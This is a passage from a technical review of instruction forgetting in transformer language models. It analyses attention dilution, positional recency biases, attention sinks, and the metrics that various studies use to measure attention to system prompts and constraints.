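Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, did this by fine-tuning existing models with a *segment-wise mask*. If $S(i)$ is the segment that contains token $i$, the mask is

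$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & j\le i\ \text{ or }\ S(i)=S(j)\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The system prompt and the user's message are separate segments, and attention in the answer remains causal. Tokens in the system prompt still can't attend to the user's message, so a chatbot can reuse the system prompt's cached keys and values for every user. But it also means the user's message still can't change the system prompt's vectors.

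Katz and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with each mask and tested them on eight sets of commonsense questions. The segment-wise mask raised every model's average score, by 0.8 points (Mistral-7B) to 6.0 points (Qwen2.5-3B), although four models scored lower on one of the eight sets. The system prompt was generic and the same throughout, and the task itself was in the user's message. The gains therefore show that the models answered questions better, and the test had no standing instruction for them to forget.

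Other results are mixed. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), models trained with both causal and two-way attention usually scored more than one percentage point higher with a prefix mask, without further training. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), two-way attention within the prompt improved decision-making scores at four of five model sizes, by up to 2.4 points, while repeated runs of the same set-up differed by 0.2 to 0.7. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), which trains models to plan the synthesis of molecules, accuracy was higher with the causal mask for every prompt format tested. With one format, top-10 accuracy was 42.5% with the causal mask and 29.4% with the prefix mask.

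None of these experiments measures how compliance with an instruction changes as the context grows, so we don't know whether two-way attention within the prompt reduces instruction forgetting. There is reason to doubt it would help much. Fixed vectors may cause a model to misread an ambiguous instruction from the start, but they can't by themselves explain why a model replies in French at turn 1 and in English at turn 8.

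Chen and colleagues' claim is right insofar as nothing in the architecture guarantees an early instruction a fixed share of attention. But the mask on its own favours the start of the text, so if causal models favour nearby words, something else must be the cause.

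## Dilution and recency: two ways attention leaves the start of the text

The causal mask favours early tokens, but an instruction at the start of the text can still lose attention in two ways. One is dilution, in which more tokens share the same total weight. The other is recency bias, in which the model favours nearby tokens. Papers on instruction forgetting often merge the two. Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues invoked recency bias, but the falling share of attention that Li and colleagues measured in conversations could come from dilution alone.

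Dilution affects any model that uses softmax attention over a growing text, and it weakens old and new tokens alike. Recency bias depends on how the model encodes position and on what it has learned, so it can differ between models and between heads of the same model.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose an instruction of $P$ tokens is followed by $t$ others, and a head gives all of them the same logit $s$. The instruction's attention share is then

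$$A=\frac{P\,e^{s}}{P\,e^{s}+t\,e^{s}}=\frac{P}{P+t}$$

A 50-token instruction gets 50% of the attention after 50 more tokens, 10% after 450 and 1% after 4,950. Every token gets the same weight, so recency plays no part. The user's input, the earlier turns and the model's own answer all count towards $t$. "Always reply in French", which is about five tokens, would get only 0.1% after 4,950 more. Placing it inside a longer system prompt wouldn't help, because the rest of the prompt takes a share of the attention too.

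Trained heads don't give every token the same logit. If each instruction token scores $b$ higher than the others, its weight is $e^b$ times as large, and

$$A=\frac{P\,e^{b}}{P\,e^{b}+t},\qquad \ln\frac{A}{1-A}=b-\ln\frac{t}{P}$$

Here is the share of a 50-token instruction for three values of $b$:

| Later tokens | $b=0$ | $b=2$ | $b=4.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 450 | 10% | 45% | 92% |
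| 4,950 | 1% | 7% | 50% |
| 49,950 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 9% |

A fixed advantage delays dilution but doesn't stop it. To hold the share at 50%, the advantage $b$ has to equal $\ln(t/P)$, which is 0 at 50 later tokens, 2.2 at 450 and 4.6 at 4,950. The required advantage grows by only 0.69 each time the later text doubles.

### How far a head can compensate

There is a limit to how large $b$ can get. Most current transformers normalise the residual vector before each attention block, which fixes its length, and the weight matrices are finite. Every logit therefore lies between $-B$ and $B$ for some constant $B$. Xiang uses this to prove that, whatever the text says,

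$$A\le\frac{P\,e^{2B}}{P+t}$$

The instruction's share is largest when all its tokens score $B$ and all others score $-B$, an advantage of $2B$. With $b=2B$, the earlier formula gives a share just under this bound. As the text grows, the share goes to zero at least as fast as $1/t$.

For trained models the bound is very loose. One can replace $2B$ with the actual gap between the highest and lowest logit that a query produces, which Xiang measured in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Before training the median gap was about 2, so the bound would start to limit attention to a 50-token instruction within a few hundred tokens. After training it was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3, so the bound has no effect until the text is more than a billion tokens long. A single token with a very high score, such as an attention sink, is enough to widen the gap, but the bound must hold even if every instruction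 token scores that high.

An advantage of 4.6 is small compared with a range of 17, so a trained head could keep half its attention on the instruction through a conversation of several thousand tokens if training had favored doing so.

Xiang also measured attention in the first block of a trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The prompt's share of attention fell as $1/t$ on average up to 2,048 tokens, with swings of about 30% in either direction. If all logits were equal, this share multiplied by $P+t$ would equal the prompt length $P$, which averaged roughly 30 tokens. The measured product was only 6 to 11, so the prompt received less than half of an equal share, but its share fell at about the rate expected from dilution. In the second block, the product rose slowly from 12 to 17, so the share fell a little more slowly than $1/t$.

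### Scaling the logits with length

Since the advantage an instruction needs grows with the logarithm of the length, one remedy is to let the logits grow in the same way. Xiang discusses such a method, Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025 after observing that attention flattens in long contexts. It multiplies every logit by $c\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. An advantage of $b$ then becomes $bc\ln n$, and the share is

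$$A=\frac{P\,n^{bc}}{P\,n^{bc}+t}$$

With $bc=\tfrac12$, a 50-token instruction gets 42% of the attention after 4,950 more tokens and 18% after 49,950. With $bc=1$, its share stays at about 98%. The logits no longer have a fixed bound, so the proof above doesn't apply, and Xiang predicts that models with this kind of scaling retain information about the prompt for longer.

The scaling magnifies existing differences in score, so an instruction gains no attention if its tokens score no higher than the rest, and loses even more if they score lower than those of a later passage.

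### Why encoder-decoders keep attending to their source

In the original transformer for translation, each decoder layer has two attention operations with separate softmaxes. One covers the words written so far and the other covers the encoded source text, so the weights on the source always add up to one, however long the translation becomes. A decoder-only model puts source and translation into a single softmax, so every word it writes competes with the source for attention weight. In *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023) named the resulting loss of attention to the source the attention degeneration problem.

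They analysed it through *sensitivity*, which is how much the attention output $z_i$ at step $i$ changes when a source vector $x_j$ changes slightly. For a source of $N$ tokens, they prove the following bounds, each with a probability of at least $1-\delta^2$:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}\right\|\le C\left(\frac1N+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right)\ \text{(separate)},\qquad \left\|\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}\right\|\le C\left(\frac1{N+i}+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right)\ \text{(shared)}$$

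The theorem adds little to the arithmetic of dilution. It assumes that every token has an equal chance of receiving attention, and the term $1/(N+i)$ is one token's share under that assumption. The other term, a square root, doesn't shrink. For a probability of 99%, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the square root is 1.52, so with 20 source tokens the shared bound is never more than about 3% below the separate one, however long the translation.

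The experiments are more informative. Fu and colleagues trained six-layer models on 13 translation directions. When they slightly changed the source vectors, the attention output in the decoder-only model changed less and less as the translation went on. That model also had the highest rate of content unsupported by the source, particularly after the fiftieth word, though the rate stayed between about 5% and 7% in every model. Its translations averaged 30.45 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 31.86 for the encoder-decoder.

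Adding a separate attention layer for the source raised the decoder-only score to 31.57, but it also increased the model from 29.3 to 35.6 million parameters, which could also explain the gain. A prefix language model, which reads the source in both directions but still has one shared softmax, reached 31.43 with no extra parameters. Most of the gap therefore closed while the source and translation still competed for attention. The decoder-only design also beat the encoder-decoder on BLEU in two of three tasks that turn structured data into text.

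A separate softmax for the source would stop the answer from diluting attention to an instruction, but the rest of the source would still dilute it. If a 50-token instruction precedes a 950-token article, again with equal logits, the instruction gets 5% of an encoder-decoder's attention to the source throughout the answer. In a decoder-only model, its share also starts at 5% but falls to 2.5% over a 1,000-token answer. In an encoder-decoder chatbot, earlier turns would be part of the source, so the instruction's share would keep falling with each turn.

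### A penalty for distance

Some models have a recency bias by design. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", so that models could process longer texts than they had seen in training. It subtracts a penalty from each logit in proportion to distance:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}-m\,(i-j)$$

The slope $m$ differs between heads and stays fixed during training. If the tokens score equally on content, the instruction's share becomes

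$$A=\frac{e^{-mt}\left(1-e^{-mP}\right)}{1-e^{-m(P+t)}}$$

With a slope of 0.01, a 50-token instruction receives 38% of the attention after 50 later tokens, 0.4% after 450, and about 10⁻²² after 4,950. Keeping half the attention after 4,950 tokens would take a content advantage of about 50, compared with 4.6 under dilution alone. The required advantage now grows linearly with distance instead of logarithmically.

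ALiBi builds a preference for nearby words into attention, though heads with gentler slopes reach further back, and relay can carry information over distances that no single head covers. This matters for the early papers because many of their experiments use BLOOM, which has ALiBi.

### Whether rotary encodings impose decay

LLaMA, the other main model in those papers, uses rotary position embeddings, or *RoPE*, as do Llama 3, Gemma and many others. RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a head compares a query with a key, the rotations partly cancel, and only the distance $r=i-j$ matters. The logit is a sum of waves, one for each pair:

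$$s(r)=\sum_m R_m\cos(\theta_m r-\varphi_m)$$

The amplitude $R_m$ and the phase $\varphi_m$ depend on the query and the key. The frequencies $\theta_m$ are fixed and range from 1 to about 1/10,000 radian per token in the standard design.

"RoFormer: Enhanced Transformer with Rotary Position Embedding" argued that RoPE makes attention decay with distance, and many later papers repeated this. The argument works when a query and key point the same way before RoPE rotates them, so that all the phases are zero. Every wave then peaks at distance zero, and the waves drift out of step as the distance grows. With other phases, the waves peak at other distances. For example, a wave with a frequency of 0.001 and a phase of 1 radian contributes 54% of its maximum at distance zero and all of it at 1,000 tokens.

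In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) support this objection with two proofs. They prove that for any query and any distance, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. They also prove that if queries and keys are random vectors with independent, normally distributed components, the expected logit is zero at every distance, so it does not decay on average. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, also finds that decay is not guaranteed for every query, key and head.

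In Gemma 7B, a trained model, Barbero and colleagues found that most heads rely mainly on the lowest frequencies. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, a wave turns by only half a radian over 5,000 tokens, which reduces its contribution to the score of a well-matched query and key by 12%. A few heads use the highest frequencies to attend to an exact position, such as the previous token. RoPE thus lets the model attend precisely to nearby positions but doesn't force every head to do so. Over long enough distances, though, even the slowest waves turn far enough to spoil a match. The swings that Xiang measured around the $1/t$ curve may come from these rotations, but nobody has tested this.

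### Locality learned from text

If RoPE allows both local and distant attention, training determines the balance. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, propose that a model learns to use the frequencies that match the distances over which its training data contain useful information. A wave of frequency $\theta$ can order distances unambiguously only up to half its period, $\pi/\theta$. They prove that if all the relevant information lies within $W$ tokens, the frequency that best separates those positions is $\pi/W$.

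The test used artificial sequences of 4,096 noisy values, in which the underlying value stayed constant within blocks. The task was always to retrieve the value 16 positions back, while the block length varied from 32 to 2,048. As the blocks grew, a small network shifted to lower frequencies. Its average frequency followed 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the prediction of $\pi$ divided by the block length. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the distribution over frequencies was nearly even before training and heavily concentrated afterwards, and it hardly changed between prompts.

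This explains how the same encoding could support local attention in one model and long-range attention in another. Ordinary text has dependencies at many scales, from fixed phrases to the structure of a whole discussion, so a model trained on it wouldn't learn a purely local pattern. But the experiments measured how models use frequencies, not how much attention a chatbot learns to give its system prompt.

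Dilution and recency also appear at different times in training. Xiang followed Pythia-160m from its random starting weights and found that attention was nearly uniform in every measured layer at first, so dilution was present before the model had learned anything. The first layer stayed close to uniform for 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. It developed a strong recency bias only between steps 1,000 and 4,000, even though the model had rotary encoding from the start.

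### How attention falls with distance

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured recency over short distances in three small models: GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B, which use learned absolute positions, and LLaMA-3.2-1B, which uses RoPE. From random positions in Wikipedia text, they recorded the attention weight on every fifth token from 5 to 95 places back, and averaged the weights at each distance over all heads and layers.

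| Tokens back | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.84% | 1.10% | 1.13% |
| 10 | 0.89% | 0.61% | 0.70% |
| 20 | 0.45% | 0.37% | 0.48% |
| 50 | 0.19% | 0.16% | 0.24% |
| 80 | 0.15% | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| Fall from 5 to 50 | 90% | 85% | 79% |

For any single query, dilution alone would give the tokens 5 and 50 places back the same weight, so most of this fall must come from a preference for nearby tokens. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that softmax arithmetic may cause some of it, if the measurements at larger distances came from later positions, where more tokens share the attention. But this effect is too small to explain the whole profile. In texts of 100 to 512 tokens, with queries spread evenly over every position that allows the distance, equal logits would produce a fall of about 44% to 55%.

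Most of the decline happens within the first 50 tokens, and then the curve nearly levels off. If it stayed level, recency would matter much less for a distant instruction than the steep initial drop suggests. If the last 50 tokens get, on average, five times the weight of equally weighted earlier tokens, the instruction's share is $P/(P+t+200)$. The table compares this local preference with pure dilution and with an ALiBi slope of 0.01, for a 50-token instruction.

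| Later tokens | Dilution only | With a local preference | With a distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 17% | 38% |
| 450 | 10% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 4,950 | 1.0% | 0.96% | practically 0 |

A local preference for recent tokens greatly reduces attention to the instruction at first, but has almost no effect by the time 5,000 tokens have followed. Dilution accounts for nearly all of the later loss. If the penalty instead keeps growing with distance, recency accounts for most of the loss. The measured profiles look more like the local preference, but they end at 95 tokens, and an instruction in a chatbot's system prompt is often thousands of tokens back. They also average over all heads, so they could hide a few that attend to distant instructions.

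### Attention sinks

The profile did not hold at a distance of exactly 100 tokens, where attention was 3.7 times as high as at 5 tokens in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 2.6 times as high in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya traced this jump to cases where the token 100 places back was the first one in the text, and they excluded that distance.

The first token is the usual attention sink, a term Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). When they examined Llama-2-7B on short sentences, the first two layers favoured recent tokens, but the heads in all the layers above attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. They attribute this to the softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to one even when a query matches nothing in the text. The surplus weight has to go somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later token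 can attend to it.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* tested whether the meaning of a text's first tokens matters by limiting Llama-2-13B to a cache of 1,024 tokens while it processed a book. With only the most recent tokens in the cache, the model's *perplexity*, which is lower when it predicts text better, was 5,158. With the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40, and it rose only to 5.60 when line breaks replaced those four. Good predictions therefore depended on keeping some tokens in the first positions, but hardly on which tokens they were.

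High attention to the start of a context is weak evidence that the model is using an instruction there. If the instruction's first token acts as an attention sink, the instruction will receive a large share of attention for reasons unrelated to its content. Many chatbots have a start marker before the system prompt, which acts as the sink instead and takes attention weight away from the instruction.

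A sink outside the instruction also slows dilution. If it has as much weight as $S$ ordinary tokens, the instruction's share is

$$A=\frac{P}{P+t+S}$$

If $S=4{,}500$, a logit advantage of about 8.4, a 50-token instruction gets 1.1% of the attention after 50 later tokens, 1.0% after 450 and 0.5% after 4,950. This share is low from the start and falls only by about half, because the new tokens take most of their weight from the sink. A low share in such a head therefore doesn't mean that later text has displaced the instruction.

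### The start, the middle and the end

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy followed the U-shaped pattern mentioned earlier and was lowest when the answer was in the middle. This differs from the "local focus" that Chen and colleagues attributed to causal language models when they cited the paper. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, position could change accuracy by more than 20%, and in the worst case the model scored below the 56.1% it achieved without any documents.

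This U-shaped curve includes a recency effect, since models used the end of the context better than the middle. But it also includes a *primacy* effect, as the mask and the residual connections would predict, so an instruction at the front would be in one of the two best places. The other early paper on instruction forgetting, by Liu and colleagues, cites *Lost in the Middle* more narrowly, for high attention at the start of sentences and between a token and its neighbours, and relies on older work for the claim that attention is local.

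A simpler test by Liu, Lin and colleagues had models find the value that belonged to a random identifier in a long list. MPT-30B-Instruct, which uses ALiBi, was again weakest in the middle, although its distance penalty is greatest at the start. So even a model with a built-in recency bias can use the start better than the middle. The equal-content calculation for ALiBi leaves out relay and the content scores that let a head pick out a distant token.

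The advantage of the start seems to shrink as inputs get longer. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long contexts, extended these tests to 128,000 tokens and placed the relevant information at six depths. Models generally did best when the information was in the most recent text. Some, including Llama-3, still favoured the beginning, but on long inputs many models found information in the middle more easily than at the start. A preference for recent text that extends over thousands of tokens could explain that reversal, as could a loss of precision at distances that were rare in training. Dilution alone can't explain it, because it would affect the start and the middle equally.

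## What attention scores show, layer by layer

The third premise of the attention explanation is that real models give an instruction little attention, or less and less as the text grows. Besides Xiang, six groups of researchers have measured attention to instructions, constraints or whole prompts, each in a different way. Their results seem to conflict. Attention falls steadily in one paper, falls in steps in another and rises in a third.

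Much of the conflict between findings comes from the metrics. A useful baseline for each metric is the value it would have if the model gave every token the same logit. Even then, the instruction's share of attention would shrink as the context grew, so a result that this dilution alone would produce is not evidence that the model gives other tokens higher logits than the instruction.

### One translation in BLOOMZ-3b

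Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOMZ-3b for translation, picked one random test example and divided it into instruction, input and response. For each layer, they computed an attention score for a span of text:

$$S_{\text{span}}=\sum_{i=e+1}^{T}\alpha_{i,e}$$

Here $e$ is the position of the span's last token and $T$ is the length of the whole text. In the middle layers, the score was considerably higher for the input than for the instruction, while attention was more even in the bottom and top layers. The paper concluded that the middle layers neglect the instruction and applied its remedy to those layers.

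The formula for the attention accumulated by a span counts only attention to the span's last token. If the instruction is "Translate the sentence from Chinese to English", the weight on "Translate" and "Chinese" doesn't count. The sum also runs over every later token, so the instruction's score includes attention from the input as well as the response and doesn't isolate what the model attends to while it writes.

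Summing attention over later tokens favours the instruction, because more tokens follow it. If the instruction ends at position 20, the input at 60 and the text at 100, equal logits would give a score of 1.6 for the end of the instruction and 0.5 for the end of the input. The middle layers showed the opposite order, so in this example they did favour the end of the input.

Recency bias could explain that, since the end of the input comes just before the response and BLOOMZ is designed to penalise attention to distant tokens. Relay could also explain it, because the last input token's representation may already contain information from the instruction.

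Chen and colleagues also computed the ratio of the instruction's score to the input's score, with and without their remedy. The remedy lowered the ratio, especially in the middle layers. By their definition, this means relatively less attention to the instruction, although they interpreted it as relatively more.

The plot may show the inverse ratio. If the definition is correct, translation improved while relative attention to the instruction's last token fell. That could happen because the remedy adds a summary of the instruction to the residual stream at later positions, which may reduce the need to attend to the original. A single example also doesn't show how common either pattern is.

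### Heatmaps of two fine-tuned models

Liu and colleagues drew attention heatmaps for two versions of BLOOMZ-7.1B, one fine-tuned on instruction-first examples and the other on instruction-last examples. They used translation examples from the training data and averaged the weights over all 960 heads across all layers. In the heatmaps, the instruction-last model attended more to the instruction while producing the response, whereas the instruction-first model attended mainly to the source text.

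With equal logits, an instruction would get the same share of attention wherever it was placed, so dilution can't explain the difference. But the two models differ in their training as well as in the position of the instruction, and either could be responsible. The comparison is also only visual, with no numbers for the size of the difference.

The heatmaps also showed high attention at the beginning of sentences and between neighbouring tokens, and each word of the translation attended to the corresponding words in the source. To write "chef", a model has to find the Chinese word for "chef" in the input. Translating therefore requires attention to the input, so a model that aligns words precisely will have less attention left for the instruction, even when it follows the instruction perfectly.

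The examples were training data that already contained the correct translation, so they included no failures for the attention pattern to explain. Both early papers also trained LLaMA models, but they measured attention only in BLOOMZ, which has a built-in distance penalty that favours nearby text.

### Flat within a reply, lower in the next

Li and colleagues generated 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B and recorded the share of attention on the system prompt at every token the chatbot wrote. The measurements come from one of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the 11th in layer 24.

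The share stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply but was much lower when it began the next one. Li and colleagues point out that under uniform attention, the share would instead fall with every token, regardless of who wrote it.

The table shows the expected pattern for a 50-token system prompt and messages of 200 tokens each. The middle column assumes equal logits. The last column assumes the chatbot's own tokens have logits 3 lower than all others, so each gets about 5% of the weight of a system-prompt or user token.

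| Reply | Equal logits, start to end of reply | Own tokens score lower, start to end of reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% to 11.1% | 20.0% to 19.2% |
| 2 | 7.7% to 5.9% | 10.9% to 10.6% |
| 3 | 4.8% to 4.0% | 7.5% to 7.4% |
| 8 | 1.6% to 1.5% | 2.9% to 2.9% |

If all logits were equal, the system prompt would lose nearly half its share of attention during the first reply. The flat stretches in the early replies contradict this. In late replies, the share would stay nearly flat even with equal logits, because 200 more tokens hardly change the length of a long conversation.

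The last column reproduces both the flat stretches and the drops. The measured pattern therefore rules out equal dilution by all tokens, but not dilution by the user's messages. Li and colleagues tracked only the system prompt's share of attention, so their measurements can't show whether this head really gives little weight to the chatbot's own text.

The flat stretches are also hard to reconcile with the attention explanation. If a model switches from French to English in the middle of a long answer, a share of attention that stays constant throughout the answer can't explain the switch. But the measurement doesn't settle this for very long answers, because each whole conversation had to fit into a window of 4,096 tokens.

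LLaMA2-7B-chat, which Meta trained further with human feedback, gave the system prompt a larger share of attention than the base model did, but that share still declined over the conversation. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that such training reduces drift without eliminating it, though they had measured the drift itself in a different model, LLaMA2-chat-70B.

### The cone account

Li and colleagues explain the flat stretches and the drops geometrically. A *cone* is a set of vectors that contains every positive multiple of its members, and a *convex* cone also contains their sums. Softmax weights are positive, so a head's output is a sum of value vectors with positive weights. If all those vectors lie in a convex cone, so does the output.

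Their theorem applies this to a simplified transformer without MLPs or normalisation. It makes three assumptions:

- The token vectors of the system prompt lie close to a cone of few dimensions.
- Every head's value and output matrices map vectors near this cone to other vectors near it.
- The input vector of each new token is the final vector that predicted it, rescaled to length 1.

Under these assumptions, everything the model generates from the system prompt stays close to the original cone. More precisely, if at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of each initial vector's length points outside the cone's dimensions, and the cone's vectors all lie within an angle $\theta$ of a central direction, then the fraction for generated tokens is at most

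$$\tilde\epsilon=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\epsilon^2+\cos^2\theta\,(1-\epsilon^2)}}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\theta=60°$, this is about 0.2. The model's own text adds little in new directions, which is supposed to explain the flat stretches.

A user's message can contain vectors that point outside the original cone, for example because it introduces a new topic or language, and the cone then widens to include them. Li and colleagues divide the volume of the original cone by that of the widened one, including directions close to the cone in each volume. If the widening adds $k$ dimensions, this ratio is at most $\epsilon^{k}$, up to a constant factor. With $\epsilon=0.1$, three new dimensions shrink it about a thousandfold. They treat the ratio as similar to the system prompt's share of attention, so a fall in the ratio represents the drop in that share between turns.

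That last step is an analogy, not a proof. The theorem limits the direction of the vectors but not how much weight each one gets. It holds for any positive weights, including equal ones, and equal weights would make the system prompt's share fall with every token of a reply. So the theorem doesn't imply a flat share. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by noting that they compare the cones without tracking how the tokens are distributed inside them.

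The assumptions are also strong. A head that subtracts its input would reverse a vector's direction and move it out of the cone, and the MLPs in a real transformer can change its direction too. Li and colleagues confirmed one supporting condition, that the lengths of the token vectors in LLaMA2-7B-chat cluster around 1.

In the most extreme version of the argument, the user's tokens point in random directions and the cone eventually fills the whole space. This can't happen in LLaMA2-7B, the model used for the attention measurements. Its vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and filling that space with positive combinations takes at least 4,097 vectors, one more than the model's context window can hold.

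### Attention to the prompt while writing code

In *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, Tian and Zhang (2024) measured how much of the last layer's attention, combined over its heads, went to the prompt as five code models solved programming tasks. The prompt's share fell gradually as the models wrote an answer. Tian and Zhang see this *attention dilution* as an important cause of errors in generated code.

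Some decline is unavoidable with this metric. When a model writes the first token of its answer, the context contains only the prompt, so the prompt's share is 100%. Any attention to the new code then lowers that share. If all tokens had equal attention logits, the share of a 150-token prompt would fall to 27% after 400 tokens of code. Tian and Zhang didn't compare their curves with this baseline, so we can't tell from them whether the models favour recent code beyond what dilution produces.

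A repeat of the analysis replaced attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the model's output scores change when an input token changes slightly. Gradients cover every route through the network, including relay through intermediate tokens, and the prompt's share again declined over the first 400 tokens. This is stronger evidence than attention from one layer, but the prompt's share still falls whenever additional tokens affect the output, even if the prompt's own effect stays the same.

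Tian and Zhang found that incorrect programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, were on average 42% longer than correct ones for easy tasks, 40% longer for medium tasks and 96% longer for hard tasks. They concluded that generating more tokens can dilute attention and reduce accuracy.

Length may instead be a sign of difficulty. Within each difficulty level, some problems need longer programs and are harder to solve, and a model that has taken a wrong approach may write more code to patch it. Correct programs were shorter for hard tasks than for medium ones, which fits this explanation if the models mostly solved the hard problems that have short solutions.

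### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which puts more text between the instruction and the answer. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects compliance on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Asking models to reason first lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models. Llama-3-8B's score, for example, fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

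The researchers then measured attention in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-4o marked the words in each prompt that stated a constraint. If $C$ is the set of those tokens and $a_j^{(\ell,t)}$ is the weight on token $j$ at step $t$, averaged over the heads of layer $\ell$, their measure is

$$\alpha^{(\ell,t)}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}a_j^{(\ell,t)}$$

The drop in attention to the constraints is the average over all tokens of the final answer without reasoning, minus the same average with reasoning. In most cases, attention was lower with reasoning. On average, the drop was larger where reasoning had reduced compliance than where it had improved compliance, particularly in the early to middle layers.

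The general drop is what dilution would produce. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, the reasoning 300 and the answer 300. Halfway through the answer, attention is spread over 250 tokens without reasoning and 550 with it. If all the logits were equal, each constraint token would get 55% less weight with reasoning.

The difference between better and worse answers is more interesting because it is the only measurement discussed here that compares attention when a model follows its instructions with attention when it breaks them. Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain this difference, since reasoning length had no meaningful correlation with compliance in the study.

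However, compliance could itself cause some of the attention. One IFEval constraint requires the model to repeat the user's request before answering. To copy the request, the model has to attend to its words, including any constraints in it. If the model skips this step, its low attention to those words is a result of breaking the instruction rather than the cause.

The measure also misses attention to copies of a constraint, because Li, Yu and colleagues counted only attention to the original prompt. In one example, a cover letter had to end with a phone number and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop when it answered directly. With reasoning, it first noted that the number must be the last text, and then left out the full stop. The final answer could draw on this note, so measured attention to a constraint can fall even as the constraint becomes easier to follow.

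Some of the failures are questionable, too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked for an Italian haiku without commas and wrote one, but the response was marked as a violation because the reasoning before it contained commas. If the attention analysis counted similar cases as failures, those cases are weak evidence of forgetting.

### More attention to constraints in wrong answers

Qi, Peng and colleagues (January 2026) found in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* that attention to constraints rises as the model writes. They took problems that a model could solve and derived constraints from its correct solutions. A constraint might require the method the model had used or a length its solution already met. They then added these constraints to the problems and tested whether the model could still solve them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% on average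 across mathematics, questions that combine several facts, and programming. Many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters still solved only 65% to 82%.

For the attention analysis, they used seven models and mathematical problems. At each step, they took the smallest set of tokens that together received half of a head's attention. If $\mathcal{T}$ is this set, $S$ is the set of constraint tokens and $N$ is the number of tokens in the context, the score is

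$$c=\frac{|\mathcal{T}\cap S|/|\mathcal{T}|}{|S|/N}$$

Qi and colleagues averaged the attention score for the constraints over all heads in the last four layers. The score rose during the answer, much more steeply when the answer was wrong. They suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with solving the problem.

The score can rise while the constraints' share of attention falls, because it is their share of the most attended tokens divided by their share of the context. Suppose the constraints take up 50 tokens. In a context of 250 tokens, they make up 20%, and if they also make up 20% of the most attended tokens, the score is 1. When the context reaches 1,000 tokens, they make up only 5% of it. If they now make up 10% of the most attended tokens, the score has doubled to 2, even though their share of those tokens has halved.

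If all logits were equal, the score would stay close to 1, so a rising score means that attention to the constraints falls more slowly than their share of the text does.

The score also depends on the number of tokens, regardless of how the weight is divided among them. If an attention sink receives more than half of a head's attention, it is the only token in $\mathcal{T}$, and the constraints score zero regardless of how the rest is distributed. If a head keeps the same proportion of constraint tokens in $\mathcal{T}$ as the text grows, the score rises in proportion to the text's length, so a longer answer ends with a higher score.

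In this study, a model can follow its instructions and still give a wrong answer. For one problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out how many crabs three people have together, using at least 18 sentences and clear headings, and avoiding the word "metal". It followed these rules and found the right number for each person (40, 36 and 46), but added them up to 86 instead of 122.

In a separate test with required keywords, eight models satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved without the constraints. The steeper rise in attention is therefore evidence about models that follow constraints but make other mistakes, which is nearly the opposite of forgetting instructions. Difficulty may also cause this rise, if a model attends more to the constraints when it struggles to combine them with the solution.

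### How the choice of metric changes the result

The metrics can conflict even for a single head. For example, a 50-token instruction's share of attention might fall evenly from 20% to 10% while the context grows from 250 to 1,000 tokens during the answer.

| Metric | Start of answer | End of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share, as in Li and colleagues and Tian and Zhang | 20% | 10% |
| Mean weight per instruction token, as in Li, Yu and colleagues | 0.4% | 0.2% |
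| Share divided by the instruction's proportion of the context, similar to Qi and colleagues | 1 | 2 |
| Total weight that one instruction token has received from the answer, similar to Chen and colleagues | 0 | 2.25 |

The first two metrics halve and the third doubles, while the last can only grow because every further token adds to the sum. The attention share is how much of the head's weight goes to the instruction. Dividing that share by the instruction's proportion of the context better shows whether the model attends more to the instruction, per token, than to other text, but a high value doesn't mean the instruction gets much weight.

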